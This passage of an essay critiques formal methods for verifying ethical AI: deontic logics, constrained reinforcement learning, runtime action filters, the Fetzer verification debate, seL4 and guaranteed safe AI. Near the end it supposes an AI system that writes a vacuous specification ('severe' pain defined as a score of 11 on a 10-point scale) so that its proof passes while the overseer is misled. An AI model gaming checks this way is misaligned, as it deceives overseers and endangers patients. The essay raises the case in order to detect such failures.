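The queries are also weak as tests of ethics. Five of the six test whether some path exists, such as one on which the aircraft eventually takes off. A path to a safe take-off can exist alongside many paths to a crash. The sixth tests whether the aircraft always stays short of a certain distance. None tests whether it avoids forbidden actions on every path, and such a test would add little because the algorithm has already deleted those actions. The real aircraft will avoid them only if somebody builds flight software that matches the model. The paper also gives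 the distances in metres in one place and in feet in another, and the model checker can't detect the discrepancy because it processes only labels.

Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, went further in combining the two kinds of logic by joining the operators of standard deontic logic with "always", "eventually" and "until", so a formula can state that a system ought always to be fair. They applied this logic to a loan-prediction system and to COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They wrote five properties for each system and used Z3, a program that checks whether formulas can be true together.

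According to Priya and Rao, both systems failed. COMPAS violated three properties:

- It should assess people on the basis of non-sensitive features.
- It should not mislabel anyone a reoffender because of race, gender or age.
- It should not label anyone a reoffender who has no prior offences.

The loan system violated two. It should always treat similar applicants alike, and it should not base decisions on sensitive attributes.

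The Z3 formulas printed in the paper can't support these results. They omit the deontic and temporal operators. The property about similar applicants should require the system to approve both or neither, but the code replaces "neither" with "not both", which makes the formula true of any system. The formula for sensitive attributes is also always true, since it requires only that the system either approve an applicant or not. Yet the paper reports that Z3 found both formulas unsatisfiable. Either system may well discriminate, but this experiment is not evidence that it does.

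One of their axioms has a similar problem. It implies that any system is ethical if it has "retrofitted" explanations, meaning ones that an external algorithm supplies. Under this axiom, attaching an explanation tool to COMPAS would make it ethical.

Some drafting errors are easier to catch automatically. Dyoub and Lisi translate ethical rules into Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from the conditions of a rule to its conclusions, then search the reachable states for gaps, contradictions, circular rules and redundant ones. The search wouldn't catch "not both" written in place of "neither", because the mistaken rule doesn't contradict anything. Dyoub and Lisi also report that very few proposals in machine ethics back their claims with a formal proof.

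### Agents that learn

People wrote the decision rules of the aircraft and of Winfield's robots. A reinforcement-learning agent works out its own, by trying actions and receiving rewards. Researchers usually model its world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for entering each state. A policy assigns an action to every state. The value of a policy π from a state s is the total reward the agent can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

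V(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + ...]

Here s₀ is the starting state s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas connected such agents to Horty's stit logic. They treated each possible sequence of states as a history and counted an action as optimal if no other action has a higher expected value. As Makarova and Abbas (2025) explain in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the agent then ought to see to it that φ when following the best policy makes φ true. To check an obligation, one computes the best policy, fixes the agent's actions to follow it, and runs a probabilistic model checker on the resulting system. For example, φ might be that the agent reaches its goal and avoids a pit with probability at least 0.5.

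This shows designers what their reward function has made obligatory, which may differ from what they wanted. If a ward robot's reward depends only on the number of doses it delivers, the check may show that it ought to skip the question about allergies. Nobody would call this a moral obligation, but it's useful to discover it before the robot works with patients.

Makarova and Abbas take a different approach in their own algorithm, which keeps the agent's mission and its rules separate. Their example is a home-care robot that has to remind somebody to take medication, help with a shower and make breakfast. The reward favours finishing quickly. A separate formula can require that breakfast follow the shower, which would be awkward to express as a reward. The algorithm handles rules of the form "with probability at least λ, Φ holds until Ψ does":

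1. Start with a policy that satisfies the rule.
2. Calculate the policy's value and, for every state, the probability of satisfying "Φ until Ψ" from there.
3. Pick a state. For each action available in it, calculate what that probability would be if the agent took the action and then followed the current policy.
4. Discard the actions for which the probability is below λ. If success is impossible from this state, keep them all.
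5. Among the remaining actions, find the one with the highest expected reward. Switch to it if this improves the policy.
6. Repeat for the other states until nothing changes.

They tested this on two small examples, one of them a robot crossing a grid. They found the best permitted policy in each case by trying every policy, and compared it with the algorithm's result:

| States | Rule | Best value | Algorithm's result |
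|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Reach state 3 with probability at least 0.4 | 71.05 | 71.05 |
| 4 | Reach state 2 without passing through state 3, with probability at least 0.56 | 69.98 | 69.98 |
| 6 | Reach state 2 with probability at least 0.3 | 78.71 | 26.03 |
| 6 | Reach the goal without entering a hazard, with probability at least 0.85 | 168.42 | Stuck at a local maximum |

In the larger example, the algorithm got stuck because no change at a single state improved the policy, although changing several states at once would have. Letting it sometimes pick a random permitted action helped, but for the hazard rule even the best setting found the optimal policy in only 42 of 100 runs. The runs took less than a sixth of a second on a laptop. Trying every policy is feasible for six states but not for 100 states with four actions each, which have about 10⁶⁰ policies.

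Makarova and Abbas also give a proof that the policy satisfies the rule at every stage, but it appears to have a gap. Suppose a robot must deliver a drug with a probability of at least 0.5. Half the time, a locked door stops it whatever it does. Beyond the door, it can take a careful route that always succeeds or a quick route that succeeds 60% of the time and earns more reward. The policy with the careful route succeeds half the time overall, so it satisfies the rule. Step 4 then accepts the quick route because 0.6 exceeds the required 0.5, and the robot's overall chance of delivering the drug falls to 0.3. The test uses the chance of success from the state in question, not from the start as the rule requires. Engineers could fix this by recalculating the probability from the start after each change, or at least by checking the finished policy with a model checker.

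The thresholds need as much attention from overseers as the rules do. A robot that satisfies the hazard rule may still fail to reach its goal safely in 15% of its runs. Makarova and Abbas say that engineers often derive such numbers from component failure rates. This is a reasonable way to decide how reliable a motor should be, but it doesn't settle how often a robot may endanger a patient.

Deontic logic also plays little part in the algorithm. The main theorem uses only the temporal formula inside the obligation, not the stit machinery. Conflicts between norms are outside its scope, so the hard cases that arose in choosing a logic remain unresolved.

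### Filtering the actions of a trained agent

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Emery Neufeld and colleagues left the trained policy unchanged and added a supervisor that checks actions as the agent runs. At each step, the supervisor translates the agent's situation into facts and passes them, with the norms and the possible actions, to a reasoner for defeasible deontic logic, which lets one norm override another. The agent then takes the compliant action with the highest learned value.

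They tested the supervisor on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player earns points for eating ghosts at certain times. A norm forbade the "vegan" Pac-Man from eating them. With the supervisor in place, he rarely ate a ghost, so his scores fell. A rule about his next move can't prevent every violation, since the ghosts move too.

The supervisor and the constrained learning algorithm have nearly opposite strengths. Overseers can change the supervisor's norms without retraining the agent, and the supervisor doesn't require the probability of every transition. But it checks only the next action. Pac-Man could enter a corridor through a series of compliant moves and be left with only moves that lead into ghosts. Makarova and Abbas's algorithm takes every later state into account, so it can avoid the corridor, provided its model of the ghosts is accurate.

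Engineers must also decide what a filter should do when no action complies. Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor looks for the least serious violation, much as the aircraft chooses the least unethical plan. Somebody must decide in advance which violations are worse for either design to work. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends verifying such choices in systems that may face only unethical options.

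Other filters enforce numerical limits. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, review several runtime designs, including Ronald Arkin's governor for lethal force and "shields", which restrict a learning agent's actions so that it satisfies a temporal formula. They object that shields treat every rule as a hard limit and need a model of the environment. Their own filter replaces a proposed action with the action u that minimises

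(distance from u to the proposed action)² + η × (size of u's violations)

where η sets the strength of the correction. They describe the filter as changing the action "only as much as is necessary to restore normative acceptability". The formula doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a robot proposes to drive at 10 km/h where the limit is 8. With η = 1, the filter chooses 9.5 km/h, which still breaks the limit. It takes η = 4 to bring the robot down to 8. But if the robot proposes 14 km/h, the same setting lets it drive at 12, so the worse proposal gets away with a larger violation. A filter of this kind suits preferences better than prohibitions, unless the designers know in advance how extreme the proposals can be.

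### Language-model agents

None of the experiments above involved a language model. Many current agents are language models that write their own plans and carry them out by calling tools, such as an email program or a patient database. AJPF can't check such an agent directly, because the model has no program in which each belief and intention is a separate item. A learned policy over six states is also very different from a language model, whose input may be any text.

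Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, accept that current techniques cannot realistically verify the internals of an arbitrary language model. They propose using formal rules in the model's training from the beginning. A reasoner would evaluate possible actions, and its results would supply training examples, feedback and harder exercises. The rules would also help select actions once the agent was in use.

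The training loop is a proposal. What Drechsler and Plump have built is a small program in C that compares actions somebody has labelled by hand. Every rule has a priority, and some rules are "hard". To compare two actions, the program works as follows:

1. If only one of the actions violates a hard rule, choose the other.
2. Otherwise, go through the priorities from the highest to the lowest, counting each action's violations at each level.
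3. At the first level where the counts differ, choose the action with fewer violations.
4. If they never differ, report that the rules do not settle the matter.

In the main example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would violate the rule protecting life (priority 100), and lying would violate the rule requiring truthfulness (priority 50), so the program chooses to lie. Nobody had to write an exception to the rule against lying, and the program still records the lie as a violation, so an overseer could see which rule the agent broke.

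The scheme gives worse results in cases Drechsler and Plump don't discuss. An action that endangers one person and an action that endangers a hundred each count as one violation of the protection of life. If the first also discloses private information, the program chooses to endanger the hundred. The sample rules also make non-discrimination a hard constraint but leave the protection of life as an ordinary priority, so the program would let somebody die if the only way to save them involved discrimination. Drechsler and Plump stress that the ordering is illustrative, and a hospital could change it, but the hospital would need a different kind of rule to distinguish one victim from a hundred.

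The labels are a greater obstacle for language models. The program receives "deliberate lie" as a value already set to true or false, so someone or something must first read the agent's message and decide whether it is a lie. For an agent that writes thousands of messages, another language model will probably do this. If that model is right 99% of the time, it will mislabel about ten messages in every thousand, and the reasoner will apply the rules correctly to the wrong labels.

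Tool calls are more promising, because they already have a fixed form that software can check. Drechsler and Plump suggest specifying tool calls and memory operations, with rules such as one that the agent never takes a dangerous action without authorisation. On a hospital ward, a filter could refuse any order for a strong painkiller unless a doctor's approval was on file. This takes a few lines of code and no theorem prover. But the doctor may have approved the order because of a summary the agent wrote, and the filter cannot check whether that summary was true.

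## What a proof shows and what it leaves open

A filter that approves an order based on a false summary has still applied its rule correctly, which matters because the case for proofs rests largely on trust. Bringsjord and colleagues described mechanised formal proofs as "perhaps the single most effective tool at our disposal for establishing trust". Their argument has four steps:

1. There seem to be only two ways to establish that software deserves trust. People can test it on many cases, or they can prove that it will behave as expected.
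2. Tests are unreliable, because software can pass every trial and still misbehave later.
3. Proofs don't have this defect. If the premises of a proof are true, its conclusion must be true too.
4. Proof is therefore the better ground for trust.

The paper leaves step 3 implicit, but the conclusion needs it.

### Whether tests and proofs compete

Step 2 is correct. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, repeats Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and then wrings its neck. Software is harder to judge from experience than most machines. After driving a car for an hour, a driver can predict fairly well how it will climb a hill. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

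However, tests can support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Suppose R2, the robot that delivers pain medication, makes 200 decisions a night, or 730,000 in ten years. If testers pick n cases at random from the ones it will meet, and it handles all of them correctly, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that R2 would average less than one failure in ten years, they would need about 2.2 million tests, all passed. That is a lot of work, but it would produce useful evidence, of the same kind the hospital accepts for the drug R2 delivers. However, the calculation assumes a random sample of the cases R2 will meet, and testers can't sample next year's patients.

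Step 3 is also correct, but conditional. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate proof with a short program in NDL, a language for writing proofs. From "Mary loves Tom" and "if x loves y, then y loves x", the program derives that Tom loves Mary, and the computer confirms the theorem. The derivation is valid, but nobody should draw conclusions about a real Tom from it, because the second premise is false of people. A conclusion also depends on any observations used as evidence for its premises.

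Step 1 is the doubtful one. Tests and proofs don't exclude each other, and sometimes they coincide. A controller with three yes-or-no inputs and no memory has only eight cases, so running all eight proves how it behaves, provided the hardware does the same thing each time. In larger systems, engineers can prove one part correct and test the rest. Some grounds for trust aren't clearly tests or proofs, such as building R1 without an arm that could reach the life-support switch.

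The 2006 paper relies on both. Bringsjord and colleagues answer the question "But How Do You Know This Works?" by saying that they have implemented and demonstrated the hospital example. For the method in general, they cite their experience with two logics. These answers are reasonable, but they are reports of successful trials, not proofs.

Step 1 also concerns a proof that software will behave as expected, whereas R2 proves only that an act is permissible. To connect the two, somebody would have to prove that R2's software carries out only acts it has proved permissible.

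### The assumptions behind a proof

Suppose the hospital has such a proof for R2, and its conclusion is that R2 never withholds pain medication from a patient in severe pain. Seven assumptions connect this theorem to the real ward:

| Assumption | How it could fail | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The code expresses what its authors meant | They write "a patient who reports severe pain", which leaves out patients who cannot speak | Human judgement on sample cases |
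| The formulas match the code | Someone writes s → ¬Ow for s → O¬w, so withholding the drug is no longer forbidden, just not required | Human review, helped by a prover that derives consequences |
| The domain facts are true | A nurse records a dose under the wrong name, so R2 concludes that this patient has had hers | Observation and audits |
| The sensors apply the predicates correctly | The speech software turns "nine" into "five", so R2 doesn't classify the pain as severe | Testing |
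| The program matches its model | In the model, R2 calls a nurse when the prover runs out of time; in the program, it moves on to the next patient | Proof or testing |
| The hardware works | A valve jams and no drug leaves the pump | Testing and maintenance |
| The prover is sound | A bug lets it apply necessitation to facts, so it can prove that whatever happened ought to have happened | Proof, or an independent check of each result |

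Only the last two software assumptions, about the program and the prover, are good candidates for further proof. Proving that the speech software recognises numbers correctly would require a formal description of every sound that counts as "nine". The proof would then assume that this description fits real patients, including some whispering through an oxygen mask, and only testing against recordings could support that assumption. A proof about the valve would also depend on a description that only testing could support.

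If each of the seven assumptions has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 7%, whether or not the failures are connected. The conclusion is then at least 93% likely to be true. That may be much better than the hospital could show by other means. The remaining doubt comes entirely from the assumptions, so making the derivation more rigorous would not reduce it.

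A longer list of facts would not be enough either, because the domain theory can be true and still leave out the fact that matters. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* describes a robot whose only rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down somebody else's red tower. But it obeys orders to stand in front of the tower and then go straight ahead, because its domain theory didn't include the fact that driving into a tower destroys it. Its programmers could add this fact, but they would then need others for a red tower hidden behind a green one, and for a green one that topples onto the red.

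If the code explicitly permits the robot to drive forward, the robot has a valid proof that it may do so. Every premise is true of the room except that permission, which the code's drafters would have qualified if they had thought of the tower.

The people around a robot are harder still to describe. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, distinguishes the correctness of a program from the correctness of a whole computer system, which includes its surroundings and its users. He notes that many faults in released software come from situations or uses the designers failed to anticipate, rather than from programming errors. A good model of the user might have to cover her beliefs about the program, her wishes, and whether she can use a mouse quickly. He thinks modelling a computer or the solar system is easy by comparison. R2's designers may assume that patients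 report their pain accurately, but a patient who is afraid of addiction may say "four" when her pain is an eight. R2 would then leave her in pain even though its reasoning and sensors had no fault.

### Fetzer's objection to program verification

Computer scientists had argued about these limits long before anyone proposed to prove that robots behave ethically. In 1969 Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, called programming "an exact science" because, he claimed, all the consequences of running a program could in principle be deduced from its text. In the dispute that followed, which Barwise recounts, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected in 1979 that bad proofs about programs would survive. Mathematicians read and criticise each other's proofs, they argued, but proofs about programs are so long and boring that hardly anybody reads them.

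Fetzer (1988) made a more fundamental objection in *Program Verification*. An algorithm is an abstract structure, so deduction can establish its properties, but a running program is part of a physical system. People can learn how such systems behave only from experience, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

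Many computer scientists were outraged. *Editorial Process Verification*, a protest letter to the journal that had printed the article, denied that verification aims at an absolute guarantee. Barwise describes a more detailed reply by William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, who argued that if engineers model a computer all the way down to its logic gates, the difference between a physical gate and its mathematical counterpart becomes too small to matter. They saw verification as a physical science that makes highly accurate predictions.

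This reply is weaker than Hoare's original claim, although he may have claimed less than his critics thought. The bibliography *Philosophy of Computer Science* includes his remark that people could predict a program's properties with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". The mathematician Richard Dudley also pointed out that Barwise had left out the words "in any given environment" when he quoted the "exact science" passage. Barwise answered that restoring them would not settle the matter, since "environment" could mean a machine's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

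Barwise thought both sides tended to confuse a model with the thing it represents. A theorem about a program is true of a mathematical model of the computer. It is also true of the real computer if the model fits, but there is usually no way to prove that it does. People believe the model fits because they built the machine or because the model has made good predictions. Barwise considered models of computers better than most in this respect, so he rejected Fetzer's pessimism about programs but shared some of it about whole systems.

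The claim that nobody can verify a program is false if taken literally. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that verification compares a program with a specification, and a specification may be logically equivalent to "true". Any program meets such a specification, and the proof takes one step. For R2, one such specification is "R2 either gives the drug or does not". A robot that never left its charging station would satisfy this, so a successful verification can mean very little.

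Ladkin also discusses Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that mathematical verification establishes nothing about how a model relates to the world and that no theory of this relationship exists yet. Smith seems right about the mathematics, but engineers can still learn something about the relationship by measuring how often a valve jams or a sensor misreads a number.

Paulson thinks Fetzer's objection works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. He adds that E = mc² is also a mathematical theorem and has quite dramatic effects in the real world. But physicists trust that equation because experiments support the theory behind it, so the comparison implies that proofs about machines need experiments too. On his blog, the historian of computing Edgar Daylight complains that most verification researchers still haven't taken the objection seriously, and that they often write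 about "a program" when they mean some other representation of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, James Moor held earlier that people can study the same program as symbols or as a physical object. If Moor is right, Fetzer and his critics were partly arguing about two descriptions of the same thing.

Bringsjord objected in 2015 that Fetzer refutes himself. According to *When Logic Meets Engineering* (De Mol and Primiero, 2015), the objection is that Fetzer's position depends on the same fallibility he attributes to computers. Fetzer reached his conclusion using a brain, which is also a physical system that can go wrong. If physical fallibility means that nobody can verify a program, it should also mean that nobody can verify Fetzer's argument.

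This reply works against the strongest reading of Fetzer, on which anything less than certainty is worthless. It does not refute the more modest claim that any conclusion about a physical machine needs empirical support. Fetzer could accept that his own argument is only very likely to be sound. The reply also creates a problem for the 2006 argument. If people may rely on fallible brains and computers to check a proof, they already accept conclusions that could turn out to be false, so that possibility is not enough reason to dismiss tests. The comparison then depends on how likely error is, and on which parts of a robot a proof makes error less likely than tests would.

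### Proof checkers

A theorem prover is usually a large program with many shortcuts that speed up its search, and any of them may contain a bug. But people don't have to trust the prover if it writes out its proof in full, because a separate proof checker can confirm that every step follows the rules.

For example, the short proof that R2's patient must get her drug infers O¬w from s and s → O¬w. To check this inference, the checker only has to confirm that the second formula consists of the first, an arrow and the conclusion. The checker does no searching, so it can be short enough for people to read and understand completely. How the prover found the proof doesn't matter. A bug in the prover may cause it to miss proofs, but a correct checker will reject any wrong proof.

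This would help with ShadowProver, whose designers did not prove it sound. The same approach works for some negative answers, since a program can check a small countermodel by calculating whether each premise is true in it. But a prover that runs out of time produces nothing comparable to check.

Checkers also weaken the objection about boring proofs, because a program doesn't get bored. Barwise suggested this in 1989, but he cautioned that mathematicians often prove one case and note that the others follow by symmetry, and he knew of no formal system with a general rule for this. A checker may therefore reject good reasoning until somebody writes it out at greater length. This is acceptable for a robot, since the prover can write out the extra steps.

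The checker also needs a justification. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) proposes studying people, programs, communities and superintelligences as different types of proof verifier, and asks whether verifiers can verify themselves. If a second program is used to check the checker, that program needs a justification instead. In practice people stop at a program they can read, run it on different machines, and compare it with checkers that other people have written. This gives good evidence that the checker is correct, but not a proof. Even a perfect checker supports only the last row of the table, because it would accept a proof from s → ¬Ow as readily as one from the intended formula.

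### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known example of verified software is probably seL4, an operating-system kernel, the part of a system that controls how other programs use the processor and memory. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof, about 200,000 lines long, that the kernel's fewer than 10,000 lines of C code behave as its specification requires. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the startup code and some low-level assembly code were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by checking the machine code itself.

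The developers still test the kernel. Paulson asked Klein what there was left to test, and Klein's answer included:

- code that the proof leaves as an assumption
- configurations of the kernel that the proof doesn't cover
- verified code, to confirm that its interface is what the designers intended
- timing and performance
- how the kernel works with other software

The third item is the most relevant for robots. The code provably meets its specification, but someone still has to check whether the specification describes what people wanted. One way is to run the system, because a surprising result may reveal an unnoticed mistake in the formulas. The timing tests would also matter on a ward, where a correct decision about pain relief is of little use if it comes an hour late.

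Paulson also mentions a study of C compilers that found bugs in CompCert, a verified compiler, but only in its unverified parts. He concludes that people don't seem to find bugs in verified code. This is perhaps the best available reason to trust proofs about software, and it is inductive because it relies on past success.

The record does not transfer directly to a robot like R2. seL4's specification covers memory, messages and access rights, which exist inside the computer in an exact form, whereas R2's covers pain and consent, which the robot has to infer from what patients say and do. Priorities also differ. De Mol and Primiero quote CompCert's developers as saying that in everyday software, the bugs a compiler introduces are negligible compared with those already in the program. If a hospital's code fails to protect patients who cannot speak, a verified compiler will preserve that failure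 in the program it produces.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The same dispute has returned on a larger scale. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed basing safety guarantees for advanced AI systems on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

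These correspond closely to the 2006 method's general truths and facts, ethical code, and prover. But the world model may include probabilities, so the result can be an upper limit on the risk of harm. For a robot like R2, the result might be that the chance of a fatal overdose on any night is below one in a million.

The guarantee can be no better than the world model. If the model leaves out an interaction between the pain drug and a common antibiotic, the proof will still be valid and the limit correct within the model, but patients on both drugs will be in more danger than the hospital believes. Direct evidence for a limit that low would require about three million nights without a fatal overdose. Without that record, the evidence has to come from pharmacology and tests of R2's parts, and people have to judge whether it is good enough to support the limit.

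Andrew Dickson raised the general objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs give strong guarantees about systems of symbols but not about the physical world, and that the AI threats people worry about most are too complex to model accurately enough. This is Fetzer's argument applied to harder examples. A defender can answer, as Barwise did, that imperfect models are often good enough. That is plausible for a pump or a braking system but much less so for a system that talks to people, because its effects depend on what they believe and how they react.

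If the system is a language model, a further obstacle is that nobody can yet realistically verify its internals, as Drechsler and Plump accept. One way around this is to leave the model unverified but require it to submit a proof that each plan is safe. A checker can then reject plans without valid proofs, which is close to the 2006 rule. This method suits plans with a fixed form and limited effects, such as a pump setting, better than a conversation with a frightened patient.

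### When AI systems write the proofs

Language models can now write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, where a checker confirms each step. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* argues that people can gain a priori mathematical knowledge this way, which doesn't depend on observing the world. On this view, the model may be completely opaque and its proof too long for anyone to survey, as long as the checker automates the way people check proofs.

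An informal proof in English gives much less assurance than a machine-checked one. A fluent argument can hide a bad step, and its translation into Lean may state a different theorem from the one in the English text.

For robots, cheaper proofs would mainly help verify the assumption that the program matches its model. If a proof has twenty times as many lines as its program, as seL4's did, few hospitals will pay for one, and fewer will pay again whenever the software changes. An AI system that could repair the proof overnight would make verification practical for much more software. It might also find proofs of permission that an ordinary prover misses, so R2 would have to stop and wait for its overseers less often.

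Specifications don't become reliable in the same way, because no checker can confirm what people meant. The risk of a wrong specification may grow if the same AI system writes both the specification and the proof. Suppose the hospital asks for a proof that R2 never withholds medication from a patient in severe pain, and the system defines "severe" as a score of 11 or more on a scale that ends at 10. No patient can meet this definition, so the theorem holds whatever R2 does. The checker will accept the proof, and an overseer who reads the theorem but not the definition will see the sentence she asked for.

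Some of these mistakes are easy to catch. The overseers can require an example of a patient to whom the rule applies, and under the definition above, no such patient exists. Test cases can also help, as they do in choosing a logic, but someone who knows the ward has to pick them, and they reveal only errors that affect at least one of the chosen cases.

In 1989, Barwise saw little reason to write specifications in a formal language except the hope that a computer could generate or check the proofs. Otherwise he preferred the English that working mathematicians use, because translating specifications into a formal language can introduce errors. Computers now generate and check proofs, so the reason for formal specifications is stronger, but his worry about translation still applies.

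### Deserving trust and getting it

Bringsjord and colleagues use "trust" in two senses in their 2006 argument. They want to establish that software should be trusted, which depends on how it will behave. They also call proofs a tool for "establishing trust", which could mean getting people to rely on the software. A proof can help show that software deserves trust without affecting whether people rely on it. A patient's family may refuse to let R2 near her even if it is extremely reliable, or they may trust it because it has a gentle voice.

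A proof can also produce more trust than it justifies. Someone who learns that a robot is "mathematically verified" may assume that the proof covers its sensors, its pump and the wisdom of its code. According to Paulson, his colleague Avra Cohn criticised such claims a year after Fetzer's article, with a better argument than Fetzer's. She concentrated on statements that exaggerated what people had verified. Barwise similarly hoped that professionals and the public would come to understand what these proofs show, since people outside computer science have to weigh the benefits and dangers of such systems.

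A hospital could solve part of this problem by publishing the theorem with its assumptions. The notice for R2 might read, "If the pain score and the drug record are correct, and the pump is working, R2 will not withhold medication from a patient in severe pain." This is less impressive than "verified", but the night nurse would know to check the score, the record and the pump.

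## Explaining the verdict to people

A published notice describes R2 in general, but a nurse who finds it withholding a dose wants the reason for that decision. Bringsjord and colleagues promised such reasons in 2006, writing that the proofs "would be explained in ordinary English". They don't describe a program that produces the English, but they do insist on a style of proof that people can follow.

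### Natural deduction and resolution

The authors called it essential to use natural deduction and avoid resolution, the method behind a number of automated provers. They wanted people to be able to oversee the robot's reasoning, and mathematicians, logicians and ethicists already argue partly by making and discharging suppositions, as natural deduction does. They described resolution as "generally impenetrable to human beings", except the few who work with such proofs professionally.

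The ward's rule about pain medication is short enough to show in both styles. As before, h means that a patient rates her pain at eight or higher, s that she is in severe pain, and w that the robot withholds her drug. The overseer wants to know why a rating of eight makes withholding forbidden. In natural deduction, the proof is:

1. h → s (general truth)
2. s → O¬w (code)
3. h (supposition)
4. s (from 1 and 3, modus ponens)
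5. O¬w (from 2 and 4, modus ponens)
6. h → O¬w (from 3 to 5, discharging the supposition)

Resolution works on "or" statements, so A → B becomes ¬A ∨ B. The prover adds the denial of the conclusion and looks for a contradiction. Its main rule takes two statements, one containing a formula and the other containing its negation, removes both and joins what is left. Simple resolution can't look inside the operator O, so let f stand for O¬w:

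1. ¬h ∨ s (general truth)
2. ¬s ∨ f (code)
3. h (from the denial of the conclusion)
4. ¬f (from the denial of the conclusion)
5. ¬s (from 2 and 4)
6. ¬h (from 1 and 5)
7. Contradiction (from 3 and 6)

The natural deduction proof translates easily into English: "Suppose a patient rates her pain at eight or higher. Then she is in severe pain. The code forbids withholding medication from anyone in severe pain, so R2 must not withhold hers." The resolution proof becomes: "Suppose a patient rates her pain at eight or higher and R2 is allowed to withhold her medication. Then she is not in severe pain. Then she did not rate her pain at eight or higher, which contradicts what we supposed." This is correct, but it never presents her pain as the reason R2 must not withhold the medication.

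Most people could follow either version at this length. The difference in readability grows in larger theories, where a resolution prover breaks rules into pieces and derives many statements that no drafter wrote. But long natural deduction proofs are hard to read too. Most nurses couldn't follow one of the hundred-line derivations from Lokhorst's experiments in any style.

Avoiding resolution altogether also has a drawback, because it rules out many of the fastest provers, including Vampire, which Bringsjord and colleagues recommended in a footnote. A reasonable compromise is to use such a prover to identify the premises the verdict needs, then have another program rebuild the argument from them in natural deduction. A proof checker can confirm the rebuilt version.

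### From a proof to an explanation

A robot's theory might contain millions of formulas, but an explanation should mention only a few. Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent define which ones in *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*. A set of norms and facts minimally explains a verdict if the verdict follows from that set and from no weaker set in the same theory. In their traffic example, drivers must use their lights in bad weather, must use them in darkness, and must pay a toll on federal highways. The first two rules explain why drivers must use their lights "in bad weather or darkness", and the definition excludes the toll rule.

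A verdict can have several minimal explanations, and Ciabattoni and colleagues count an explanation as complete only if it lists them all as alternatives. Suppose, for example, that the code also obliges R2 to give any dose a doctor has ordered. If R2 cites only the patient's severe pain, the nurse may expect the duty to end when the pain score falls to five, although the doctor's order still stands.

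A minimal explanation can also be a bad one. Ciabattoni and colleagues return to the data-protection case, in which a company ought to process data lawfully and ought to erase any data it has processed unlawfully. Even in the weakest of their three logics, the duty to erase followed from just two premises, that the company ought to process the data lawfully and that it is settled that it did not. The erasure rule does not appear in this explanation. The same premises would also "explain" a duty to sell the data, because together they imply every unconditional obligation. Ciabattoni and colleagues fix this with an operator that records which fact triggered an obligation. The explanation then includes the erasure rule and the unlawful processing, as a lawyer's would. The choice of logic therefore affects the reasons a robot gives as well as its verdicts.

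The next step is to drop routine lines. The ward robot's original proof used axiom A3 to get from "R2 ought to give the drug" to "R2 may give the drug", and people at the bedside don't need to hear that step. An engineer might also drop "a score of eight or higher counts as severe pain" as routine, but a pain specialist might dispute it. It seems safer to cut axioms first and to keep rules, facts and definitions for as long as possible.

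Different listeners also need different amounts of detail. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) proposes several levels of detail for proofs about everyday sentences. The simplest level lists only the relations between words that the inference needs. Fuller levels add the rules of inference or the shape of the proof, and the last contains the whole proof. A hospital could similarly give the family one sentence, the nurse the rule and the facts, and an investigator the whole proof. If a program extracts all three from the same proof, the short versions can't rely on a premise that is missing from the long one.

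Finally, somebody has to put the operators into words, and small differences in English have large consequences:

| Formula | Meaning in English |
|---|---|
| O¬w | R2 must not withhold the drug |
| ¬Ow | R2 does not have to withhold the drug |
| ¬O¬w | R2 is permitted to withhold the drug |

"R2 may withhold the drug" would be a poor rendering of the last row, because a worried relative could take it as a prediction.

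The oldest method uses templates, which assign a fixed English phrase to each rule of inference. Felty and Hager, in *Explaining Modal Logic Proofs*, generated English from proofs whose rules corresponded to techniques people use. Each step gets its own phrase, so the text matches the proof but cannot summarise it. Each new rule also needs a new template.

### Why this, despite that?

People often ask for a reason because they expected something else. The nurse knows that R2 has a duty to relieve pain, so she wants to know why it is withholding the drug despite that duty. Van Berkel (2023) studies such "deontic explanations" in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* and notes that people sometimes understand the reasons behind an obligation but still disagree with them.

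In *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue*, van Berkel and Straßer model explanation as a formal dialogue. One party states an obligation, and the other asks, "Why this, despite that?" Each argument gives reasons either for an obligation or for why a norm does not apply in the present situation. An argument of the second kind defeats every argument that relies on that norm.

Their example is Chisholm's, with Billie in place of Jones. Billie isn't going to help her neighbours. When she asks why she must not tell them she is coming, despite her apparent duty to tell them, the answer goes like this:

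1. Billie isn't going, and the code forbids telling the neighbours in that case. So she ought not to tell them.
2. There is an argument on the other side. She ought to go, and if she goes, she ought to tell them. So she ought to tell them.
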